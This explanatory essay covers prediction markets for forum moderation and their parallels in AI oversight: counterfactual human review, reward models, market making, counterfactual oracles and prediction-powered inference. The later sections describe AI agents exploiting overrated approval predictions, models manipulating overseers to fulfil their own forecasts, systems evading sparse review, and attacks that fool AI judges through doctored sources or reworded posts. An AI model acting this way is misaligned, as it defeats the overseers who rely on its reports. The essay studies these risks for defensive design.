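A price that is hard to manipulate can still be wrong. Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall, according to the records that Rasooly and Rozzi cite. For example, its markets priced near 40% have resolved yes about 40% of the time. However, this is little evidence that the thinnest markets are useful. If 30% of the forum's posts deserve removal and every post is priced at 0.30, the prices are perfectly calibrated, but the moderators can't use them to decide which posts to remove.

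Wall Street's election betting allows a rough comparison between busy and quiet markets. Volume in years when New York elected only a governor or a mayor was less than 40% of volume in presidential years. Rhode and Strumpf found that favourites won more often than the odds implied, and that betting on them would have earned large profits in the races for governor and especially for mayor, even after a 5% commission. This fits the idea that odds are less accurate when less money is bet. But volume was almost the same for mayors as for governors, so it cannot explain why the mayoral odds were worse, and the sample includes only 14 mayoral races.

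Giving traders more money did not make prices more accurate in a laboratory experiment by Deck and colleagues. The correlation between prices and the best possible estimate was slightly lower when each trader had 450 units instead of 300, but there was only one session of each type, so the difference may be due to chance.

Who has the information probably matters more than how many people trade. The introduction to *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) summarises experiments by the economist John Ledyard. He found that markets tend to work well when many traders each know a little, and that prices may be uninformative when only one or two people know anything. Post 613 is an example of the second case, since only the toxicologist has read the study. Fifty more traders who have read only the headline would raise the volume without improving the price, and they might push it back towards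 0.80 after she has corrected it.

The forum could test how its subsidy affects the accuracy of prices by setting L at $50 on a random half of its posts and $200 on the other half, then comparing how well closing prices predict the verdicts in each half. It would need at least several months of verdicts to see a difference.

### AI traders in ten-dollar markets

The forum's numbers give a rough test of Buterin's claim that AI traders could make even a $10 market informative. Suppose the forum caps its subsidy at $10 per market, which sets L at $14.43. If a verdict were certain, a trader who correctly moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70 would expect to gain $1.19. If only 2% of markets were resolved, she would expect 2.4 cents, so a program that could read a thread for a cent would make a profit. The forum would pay at most $200 in subsidies for its 20 judged posts.

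The claim is less plausible for posts that need research. If finding and checking the toxicologist's study cost 50 cents in computing, the program would need a resolution rate of at least 42% to break even. AI traders at this price would mostly supply quick readings, which are least likely to match the panel on posts where deliberation changes people's minds.

Traders that are cheap to run should be better at undoing crude manipulation. An author could push a price from 0.70 to 0.30 with $12.22, losing 10 cents on average, and any program that had already read the thread would make 10 cents on average by pushing it back. The author could keep pushing, but over 50 rounds he would lose about $5 on average and tie up about $610. A program that opposed him every time would have to tie up just as much.

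Bots that look for mispriced markets do a large share of the trading on Manifold. They were active throughout Rasooly and Rozzi's experiments, but most of each deliberate price change in the play-money markets still remained after a week. So having automated traders in a market does not guarantee that anyone will correct a small error. This is weak evidence about current AI, because the experiments ended in February 2025 and many of the bots may have followed simple rules without reading about the question.

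A model's record on ordinary forecasting questions would not settle the matter either, because those questions have factual answers. The forum could instead try AI traders on the old verdicts it keeps private for testing forecasters, to see whether the traders do better than a single quick reading by the same model. The test should include posts written to fool AI readers. An author with access to the same model could reword his post until the model predicted it would stay up, without ever placing a bet.

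### Judges with something to gain

The money at stake can also lead people to pressure whoever decides the outcome. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decide disputed outcomes. They stake their tokens on an answer, and those who vote with the minority lose their stakes to the majority, according to an edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* on disputed markets. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote, as in peer prediction. Holders also have a reason to vote truthfully, because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the system.

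The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He had vowed to dress in military style until the war ended. Traders bet more than $100 million on the question according to Astral Codex Ten, or more than $200 million according to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. At a NATO summit he wore an outfit that the BBC and other outlets called a suit. The market first resolved yes, but UMA holders disputed the result and the final answer was no. A well-known menswear commentator thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not see it as one.

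Astral Codex Ten treats this as an honest disagreement about an ambiguous rule. The a16z crypto essay raises a different concern: large UMA holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. Even if these holders vote fairly, other traders have reason to doubt that they do.

The resolution of another Polymarket contract, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, was more clearly wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who had bet on yes waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few holders were voting, then pressed for a yes even though the deal had fallen through. An employee arrived two minutes before the deadline and recommended no. Polymarket then saw that it was too late to change the vote and switched its recommendation to yes, which won with 99%.

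Astral Codex Ten argues that such stories get too much attention, since Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and a few are bound to go wrong. That is a fair defence of Polymarket, but the forum resolves only 20 markets a week, so one corrupt verdict would be 5% of the evidence its traders see that week.

The forum's contracts pay on the panel's vote, so the panel has to resolve any ambiguity about whether a post breaks the rules. The forum should still exclude panellists who hold a position on the post they are judging, because even if it chooses them after trading closes, some may have bet earlier as ordinary users, perhaps through anonymous accounts.

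### Bribery and lobbying

A larger subsidy makes a bribe more valuable. Suppose a trader moved a price from 0.50 to 0.70 and then learns that the panel will judge the post. Turning a 70% chance of a yes verdict into a certainty is worth $25 to her if L is $100, and $1,271 if L is $5,000. Each panellist earns $100 for the hearing, and she needs only three of their votes. The forum could keep the panellists' names secret until they have voted. It could also hold a secret ballot, so that she could not be sure that anyone she paid had voted as agreed unless the vote was unanimous.

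Traders who expect bribery will include it in their prices. If the chance of a yes verdict without bribery is 30%, and traders think there is a 10% chance that someone will pay for a yes verdict, the price should be 37 cents. The forum would then moderate posts using prices raised by the expectation of bribery, even when nobody has paid a bribe.

Lobbying works the same way. Suppose a company that sells food supplements has 100 posts on the forum, of which the panel will judge about two. If the company persuades panellists to be lenient in those two cases, traders will expect leniency towards its other posts and lower their prices, which could protect 98 posts that no panel sees. Under ordinary moderation, the company would have to influence every decision separately.

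Abramowicz claims that evaluations made after a decision will be less politicised than the decision itself. This makes some sense, because an interest group has less reason to pressure an evaluator whose opinion can no longer change the policy. McCluskey doubts the claim in his review of *Predictocracy*. The supplement company's case gives one reason for doubt, since each verdict affects what traders expect from the next. An evaluator might also be reluctant to condemn a policy that their own party supported.

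Choosing evaluators at random and at the last moment should make lobbying harder, because lobbyists would not know whom to approach. Lobbying would be much easier under another of Abramowicz's proposals, which Hahn and Tetlock mention, in which the market forecasts a cost-benefit analysis that a designated expert will carry out later. Traders would know that lobbyists could spend years cultivating that expert.

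The price may also sway panellists who see it, which would reward traders for exaggerating. Traders on Manifold seem to have treated random five-point pushes to the price as information, and panellists might do the same. The forum can ask panellists not to look up the price, but it cannot easily stop them if the market is public. To measure this effect, it could convene two panels on some posts, show the price to only one of them, and see how often the verdicts differ.

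### AI judges

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes in the essay from a16z crypto that a language model should decide how markets resolve. Whoever creates a contract would choose the exact model version, the prompt and the information sources, and record them on a blockchain before trading opens. Traders could inspect these choices before betting, and nobody could change them later. a16z crypto invests in this sector, so it has an interest in solutions that use blockchains.

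People could tamper with the sources a fixed model uses, even though the model has no money at stake and cannot take a bribe. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War. Shortly before the contract resolved, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and traders who had bet on a capture won. Hall accepts that people could plant false stories in the same way, and recommends using several independent sources. He also mentions that someone could corrupt a model's training data, though this would take a lot of money and planning.

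Hall argues that an AI judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," because traders can allow for its tendencies. That may be enough for people who only want a fair bet, but not for the forum, which acts on the prices and would inherit the model's predictable mistakes. Fixing the model in advance also lets an author run private copies on different drafts until one gets the verdict he wants.

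If the forum trusted an AI judge, it would hardly need a market. The model could judge all 1,000 posts directly, probably for much less than one panel hearing costs. Traders could do little more than run the same model and bet on its answer. The market is useful only if the forum wants to know what its human panel would conclude.

Astral Codex Ten suggests giving language models the smaller role of writing contract rules that cover every odd case they can generate. The forum could have them write the procedural parts of its contracts, such as what happens if a panellist falls ill or the author deletes the post. An AI could also check that each hearing followed the published procedure, while the five panellists would still decide the case.

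## Training an AI to predict its overseers' considered approval

If programs did all the trading on its posts, the forum could replace the market with a single model trained to forecast the panel's verdicts. A company could use the same method to supervise an AI that acts on its own. Suppose its AI purchasing agent considers 10,000 orders a month. Managers would need two hours with the contract, the budget and the supplier's record to judge one order properly, so they judge only 100, chosen at random. A model predicts their verdict on all 10,000, and the agent places the orders with a predicted verdict of approval. The aim is to predict *reflective approval*, meaning what an overseer would approve after adequate time, information and argument, rather than at first sight.

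Most parts of the market have a counterpart in machine learning.

| In the market | In training |
|---|---|
| A question | A proposed action or answer |
| Traders | A model, or several competing models |
| The price | The predicted chance of approval |
| Profit and loss | The training signal |
| The draw | The random choice of cases for review |
| The panel's verdict | The overseers' judgement after long study |
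| A void market | A case from which the model learns nothing |

After the managers judge an order, a training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the squared error (y − p)², where p is the predicted chance of approval and y is 1 if they approve and 0 if they don't. This moves p by an amount proportional to y − p. If the managers would approve 70% of orders that look like this one, and they review a fraction q of all orders, the average movement per order is proportional to q(0.70 − p). That is zero only when p is 0.70, so rare review doesn't change the model's target or, similarly, a trader's honest price.

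Offsetting a low resolution rate also costs less with a model than with traders. To offset a 2% rate, the forum had to make its markets 50 times deeper and keep $69,300 in reserve. A training program can multiply its adjustments to the model by 50 at no extra cost. But larger adjustments don't contain more information, and the model still has only 100 verdicts a month from which to learn what the managers think.

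### Virtual moderation

Christiano's 2016 plan, which he called "virtual moderation", was to have a model predict a moderator's judgements. He did not think software could yet understand comments well enough to judge them from their text, so he expected the model to rely mainly on users' votes. If the moderator usually hides the comments that a certain user downvotes, the model gives that user's votes a lot of weight.

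When a reader asked why this would withstand a determined attacker, Christiano pointed to a *regret bound*. Regret is the difference between a model's total error and the total error of the best predictor in some set, chosen with hindsight. He did not specify an algorithm, but a textbook one shows how such a bound works. Suppose the forum treats each of N users as a separate predictor. It gives them equal weights at first, and after each verdict it multiplies each user's weight by e^(−2 × squared error). The model combines the users' forecasts according to their current weights. For any sequence of judged posts,

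model's total squared error ≤ best user's total squared error + (ln N)/2

With 1,000 users, the last term is 3.45. Spread over one week's 20 verdicts, it is 0.17 per post, which is almost useless as a guarantee, because always answering 0.50 gives an average squared error of only 0.25. Over a year's 1,040 verdicts, it falls to 0.003 per post.

The random draw extends this guarantee to posts that nobody judges. The model makes each forecast before the draw, so on average 2% of its extra error falls on judged posts. Over a year's 52,000 posts, its expected total error can therefore exceed the best user's by at most 3.45 ÷ 0.02, or 173. This excess is small per post, but a forecast of 0 for a post that the moderator would remove adds only 1 to the total, so the bound would allow the model to be completely wrong about 173 posts a year that the best user gets right.

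The weights work much like traders' wealth, since good forecasts increase a user's influence and bad ones reduce it. However, the bound compares the model only with the best predictor available, and an attacker can make the whole prediction problem harder. In one reader's example, the attacker posts comments that the moderator is sure to hide and uses fake accounts to vote on them in a fixed pattern, with account 1 always voting up and account 2 always voting down. Once the model has learned that this pattern means "hide", the attacker uses the accounts to vote the same way on a comment he dislikes. He could also post so much dull spam that ordinary users tire of downvoting it, which would leave the model with only his own votes to learn from.

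Christiano replied that this would cause no more error in total than posting the same spam without the voting trick. He agreed that the trick would give people more reason to post spam that is hard to detect, which could be a serious problem. He thought a forum would have to limit fake accounts, for example by charging newcomers a modest fee or checking their identities.

### Occasional review of an AI's actions

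Christiano has proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems that trade assets, operate machinery or make other decisions faster than people can follow. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, which happens with a small probability, say 0.001%, the system consults a person. Either way, the system predicts the feedback the person would give after heads and acts on that prediction. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study this arrangement.

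At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone on about ten of them. The person can take a long time over each, because the system doesn't wait for the answer. Christiano notes that a group could take the person's place, and even imagines a whole democracy doing so. The system must be unable to foresee how the coin will land, so that it has to forecast what people would say if asked, as the forum's traders do.

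Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. Reviewers might forget how to do the job, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. The model also needs examples to learn from, but he expects a sophisticated AI to need very few because it can use other evidence about what people want. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need to see a box dropped to know that the speaker would object.

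He also proposes a test in which the organisers record the circumstances of a decision and ask both an AI and a person to predict what a much longer deliberation would conclude. If the AI predicts better, he argues, the objection to letting it decide becomes substantially weaker. A person who must decide quickly or under emotional pressure might easily predict worse than the AI. For the purchasing agent, the managers could compare the model's predictions with their own two-minute judgements on the 100 orders that they later study for two hours.

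Christiano says that with a strong predictor, any failure would be either a mistaken prediction or something that would also have gone wrong with a human overseer. He admits that the arrangement does not make a system accept supervision. A flexible system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities, so its designers must either make that impossible or ensure that it has no such motive.

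Christiano later outlined a plan in which reviews train both the planning AI, which chooses the actions, and the model that predicts approval. People would evaluate a random sample of the planning AI's decisions with help from other AI systems. These evaluations would have to be good enough that an action would have a low expected reward whenever the planning AI knows people would dislike it on reflection.

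An AI that looks for highly rated actions will tend to pick ones that the rating model overrates. Suppose the purchasing agent compares 100 suppliers, and the managers would have a 60% chance of approving each one. If the model's predictions are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest prediction will be about 85%. The agent picks that supplier, but the real chance of approval is still 60%. The model's predictions may be accurate on average over all 100 suppliers and still be far too high for the one the agent picks.

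Reviewing the orders the agent actually selects would reveal this error. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano contrasts this ongoing review with the usual practice of collecting labelled examples, training a model on them and then deploying it. Old examples become less relevant as conditions change, and they may contain coincidental patterns that don't hold later. If reviewers keep labelling a random sample of current cases, any case the system handles may become a training example.

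### Choosing between two answers

Hanson's contest for the best explanation, from his post *Markets that explain, via markets to pick a best*, is close to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method that companies use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. One reader of Hanson's post noticed the similarity and called a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences "our approach", so the reader was presumably one of its authors.

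The mathematics supports the comparison. In Hanson's contest, a trader who buys a share in an entry at price p expects a profit of (2a − 1)p(1 − p), where a is the chance that the judge prefers the entry to a rival. Now let p be the probability that a language model gives a certain answer, and let a judge compare its answers with those of a frozen copy of itself. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities by a standard formula. Under that formula, the rate at which the model's chance of winning rises with its score for the answer is

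½ × (2a − 1)p(1 − p)

which is exactly half the trader's expected profit. Both the profit and the training signal push p up when the judge prefers the answer and down when the judge prefers its rivals.

The reader pointed out that training, unlike Hanson's contest, does not need a procedure for claims of copying. This is probably because one model produces all the answers, so nobody has to decide who deserves the prize. The reader also thought that many open questions about making AI safe could be restated as questions about markets. The hardest of these concerns the judge. Hanson's contest needs a trusted judge to compare two explanations, but developers will eventually want answers to questions that no trusted judge can answer. The reader thought that betting on later events instead would raise problems much like the usual ones in AI safety.

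### Predicting where an opinion will end

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) deals with part of that difficulty by helping the judge. It proposes training two models. For a given question, the first predicts what a person will think at the end of the procedure. The second then writes an argument, and is rewarded more the further the argument moves that prediction. The first updates its prediction in light of the argument, and the two continue until the predictions stop changing. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final opinion, which determines the first model's score.

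For post 613, the predictor might start by giving an 80% chance that a reader will want the post removed for its claim about the food additive. The arguer cites the toxicologist's study, and the prediction drops to 30%. The arguer then points out that the study used unrealistically high doses, and the prediction rises to 60%. If no further argument changes it, and the person who has read everything also says 60%, the predictor's last forecast was right. After enough training on other questions, the predictor should give 60% immediately. The developers would then keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

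Hubinger started from a market in which a trader can influence the event that people are betting on. If the price of a yes share is p and she can change the true probability to r, she expects a return of (r − p)/p from buying yes shares when r is above p, or (p − r)/(1 − p) from buying no shares when r is below p. At a price of 50 cents, a trader who can raise the probability to 70% expects a 40% return. A price that is stable despite such traders must already reflect everything they might do. In Hubinger's version, the traders' actions are arguments, so a stable prediction should show what the person would think after hearing every argument.

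The arguer must care only about its next argument. In the example, it earned 50 points for the first argument and 30 for the second. An arguer that planned ahead could mislead the person first and correct the mistake later, or split one good argument into many small pieces. Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's earlier proposal, "How to buy a truth from a liar", because a liar who planned ahead would split information this way. Hubinger thinks developers can enforce this short-sightedness, because detecting whether a model plans several steps ahead should be easier than finding out how far ahead it plans.

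*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows what can go wrong when an informant is rewarded for an immediate change of mind. In its example, a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises the forecast to 40%, but extra context lowers it to 20%. If the event happens, the claim alone improves the forecaster's logarithmic score by 1.39, while the claim with its context improves it by only 0.69, so the informant leaves out the context. Market making reduces this problem if it continues for another round, because the arguer can then earn 20 points by supplying the context. The paper's mechanism extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe it as imperfect.

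Reviewers must also keep the information that helped them decide what to read. Suppose someone choosing dinner learns that rice is unhealthy and legumes are toxic, and then learns that boiling removes the toxins. If she uses the last fact only to decide which warnings to read, and forgets it when she chooses the meal, she will choose rice. A manager could make the same mistake after learning that a warning about a supplier is out of date.

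One reader of Hubinger's post objected that the person still has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, and might stop changing their mind while still wrong. The reader thought *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, could handle harder questions. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. In a debate, one side can challenge the half of the list where the other made a mistake, and keep halving until it reaches the mistake in ten steps. Under market making, the person might need to read 1,023 additions.

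A reply proposed letting the person consult the predictor about smaller sums. Once the predictor can correctly add 512 numbers, one argument combining two such sums is enough to answer the larger question. By repeating this, the predictor could learn to add lists of any length. But the person must rely on the predictor's earlier answers, so a mistake about a short list could spread to every longer one.

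Few people have tested market making. Holmes built a small version in 2024 (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*) and showed that language models could play the two roles, but left out the training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (*From Competition to Coordination*, 2025) used one model as both predictor and arguer on questions with known answers. They stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other, and compared the final answer with the first.

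The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the set of questions, while the GPT models gained 2.7 points on questions about common misconceptions and lost 1 point on questions about justice. Two of OpenAI's open models did worse on four of the five sets. The arguers aimed to change the prediction, whether or not it was right, but Gho and colleagues did not test models that were trying to deceive. They also did not try to predict any person's considered opinion. Some of the gains may have come from letting a model think for longer, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether market making would work for the forum.

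### Measuring the average error

Random selection helps the market and the trained model in the same way. Because the 100 reviewed orders are drawn at random, the model's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all 10,000. The managers can use this estimate to correct the model's predictions in aggregate.

The statistical method for doing so is *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. In its simplest form,

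estimate = average prediction on all cases + average of (verdict − prediction) on reviewed cases

Suppose the model predicts an average approval of 80% for the 10,000 orders. On the 100 reviewed orders it predicted 79%, but the managers approved 70%. The model overestimated approval by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 71%. If its prediction errors have a variance of 0.14, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. With the managers' verdicts alone, which have a variance of 0.21, the margin would be 9 points, and it would take 150 reviews to get the same precision.

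In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) found gains of up to this size when they used GPT-4's labels to help evaluate other models. Their method also lets the organiser multiply the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the model completely. With the best factor and enough data, the estimate should be at least as precise as one based on human labels alone.

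The best number of reviews depends on their cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best random review rate for estimating an average on a fixed budget. Let c be the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a review, E the model's mean squared error and V the variance of the verdicts. The rate is

√(c × E/(V − E))

as long as E is smaller than V/(1 + c). In the purchasing example, E is about 0.15 and V is 0.21. If a review costs $100 and a prediction costs one cent, the managers should review about 1.5% of the orders they get predictions for. If a prediction cost $1, they should review about 15%. When E is too large, the model adds nothing useful, and they should spend the whole budget on reviews.

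Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule for reviewing cases more often when the model is likely to be wrong. The rule gives every case some chance of review and divides each correction by that chance, as inverse-probability scaling does in a market. *Venire* (2024) describes software that recommends moderation cases for panel review when it predicts that moderators will disagree. The moderators who tried it thought it could reveal disagreements they were missing. A panel that saw only the recommended cases would miss mistakes in cases that look easy, as would a judge who saw only disputed posts.

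In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used prediction-powered inference at Amazon to test whether rewriting customers' queries improved a shopping service's search results in India. They combined 100 queries that people had labelled with 8,400 that only a model had labelled. The method identified the best of three versions of the search system, and a later trial on a limited number of customers confirmed the choice.

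They also tested it on public data for which they knew the right answer. Estimates from the model's labels alone were significantly biased. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 300 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.45, but with 60,000 Sonnet labels it was 4.45 again, and with 60,000 labels from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku it was 4.80. More predictions therefore did not reliably make up for having few human labels. Newer models would probably make smaller errors, but a model's predictions would have to remove 90% of the variance in the human verdicts to make each verdict count as ten.

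### Rare but serious errors

A good average gives little protection against a few disastrous orders. If the managers review each order with probability q, the chance that they see at least one of k grave errors is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Number of grave errors | Review rate of 0.001% | Review rate of 1% | Review rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 87% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 95% | 99.8% |

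There must be about 3/q errors for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 300,000 errors at Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001%. Similarly, if the managers review 100 orders and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of orders contain a grave error, so almost 300 of the 10,000 could still contain one.

The table assumes that the managers recognise every grave error they see. If they miss half, their chance of catching at least one of 100 errors at a 1% review rate falls from 63% to 39%. They also review orders after the agent has acted, so an error may have done harm before they catch it. All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not its overseers review a case.

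The managers can do better if they know where grave errors are likely. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 orders are large enough to do serious damage. If the managers spend 80 of their 100 reviews on those, each of the 500 has a 16% chance of review, and the chance of seeing at least one of ten grave errors among them rises from 9.6% to about 83%. It would be better still to check the most dangerous orders before the agent places them, though neither precaution helps with dangers that nobody expected.

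In a market, a trader may still correct a mistake outside the sample in the hope of profit. A trained model has no money at stake and may face no rival traders. If it has wrongly learned that the managers approve of everything from a certain supplier, its predictions will stay wrong until a review contradicts them. The company could train several models and compare them, as Deep Funding does in its contests, and send the managers some of the orders on which the models disagree. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

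### Predictions that change the verdict

A prediction can also influence the people whose verdict it predicts. In the earlier example of a panel that moves halfway towards any forecast it sees, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting 100%. A model rewarded only for its score would learn to do the same by trial and error. If it also wrote explanations, it would have many more ways to make its predictions come true.

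Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a remedy called the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. On a small random share of occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, people can read the answer, but the oracle earns no score. Since the scored answers can't influence anyone, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

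Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this is a form of online supervised learning, a familiar kind of machine learning. One reply to *Problems with counterfactual oracles* gives the reasoning for the design. A model learns to manipulate people if manipulation earns it a high reward. Hiding all of its answers would prevent this but would also make the model useless. The solution is to separate training episodes, in which no person sees the answer and an automated system calculates the reward, from episodes in which people use the answers and the model learns nothing.

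The purchasing company can easily do this by hiding the predicted approval from the managers who review an order. The managers must still see the order itself, so they should judge it from a record of what the agent knew when it made the decision. In Christiano's scheme, feedback may come long after a decision, when its outcome is known. A manager who knows that a supplier later went bankrupt may condemn an order that was reasonable at the time.

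Other models can undermine the precaution. Suppose two companies each train a model to predict the same official's rulings, and each hides its own predictions on a random 1% of cases. When one company hides a prediction, the official can still see the other company's prediction 99% of the time. If the visible predictions influence the rulings, each model learns to predict rulings that the other has shaped. The companies could avoid this by hiding their predictions on the same randomly chosen cases.

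Even if the prediction is hidden on 100 orders, the managers can also be influenced by the predictions they see on the other 9,900. If they see the model approve a certain kind of contract every day for a year, they may come to think that approving it is company policy and do so themselves in a review. To check for this, the company could give some of the same orders to reviewers who have never worked with the model.
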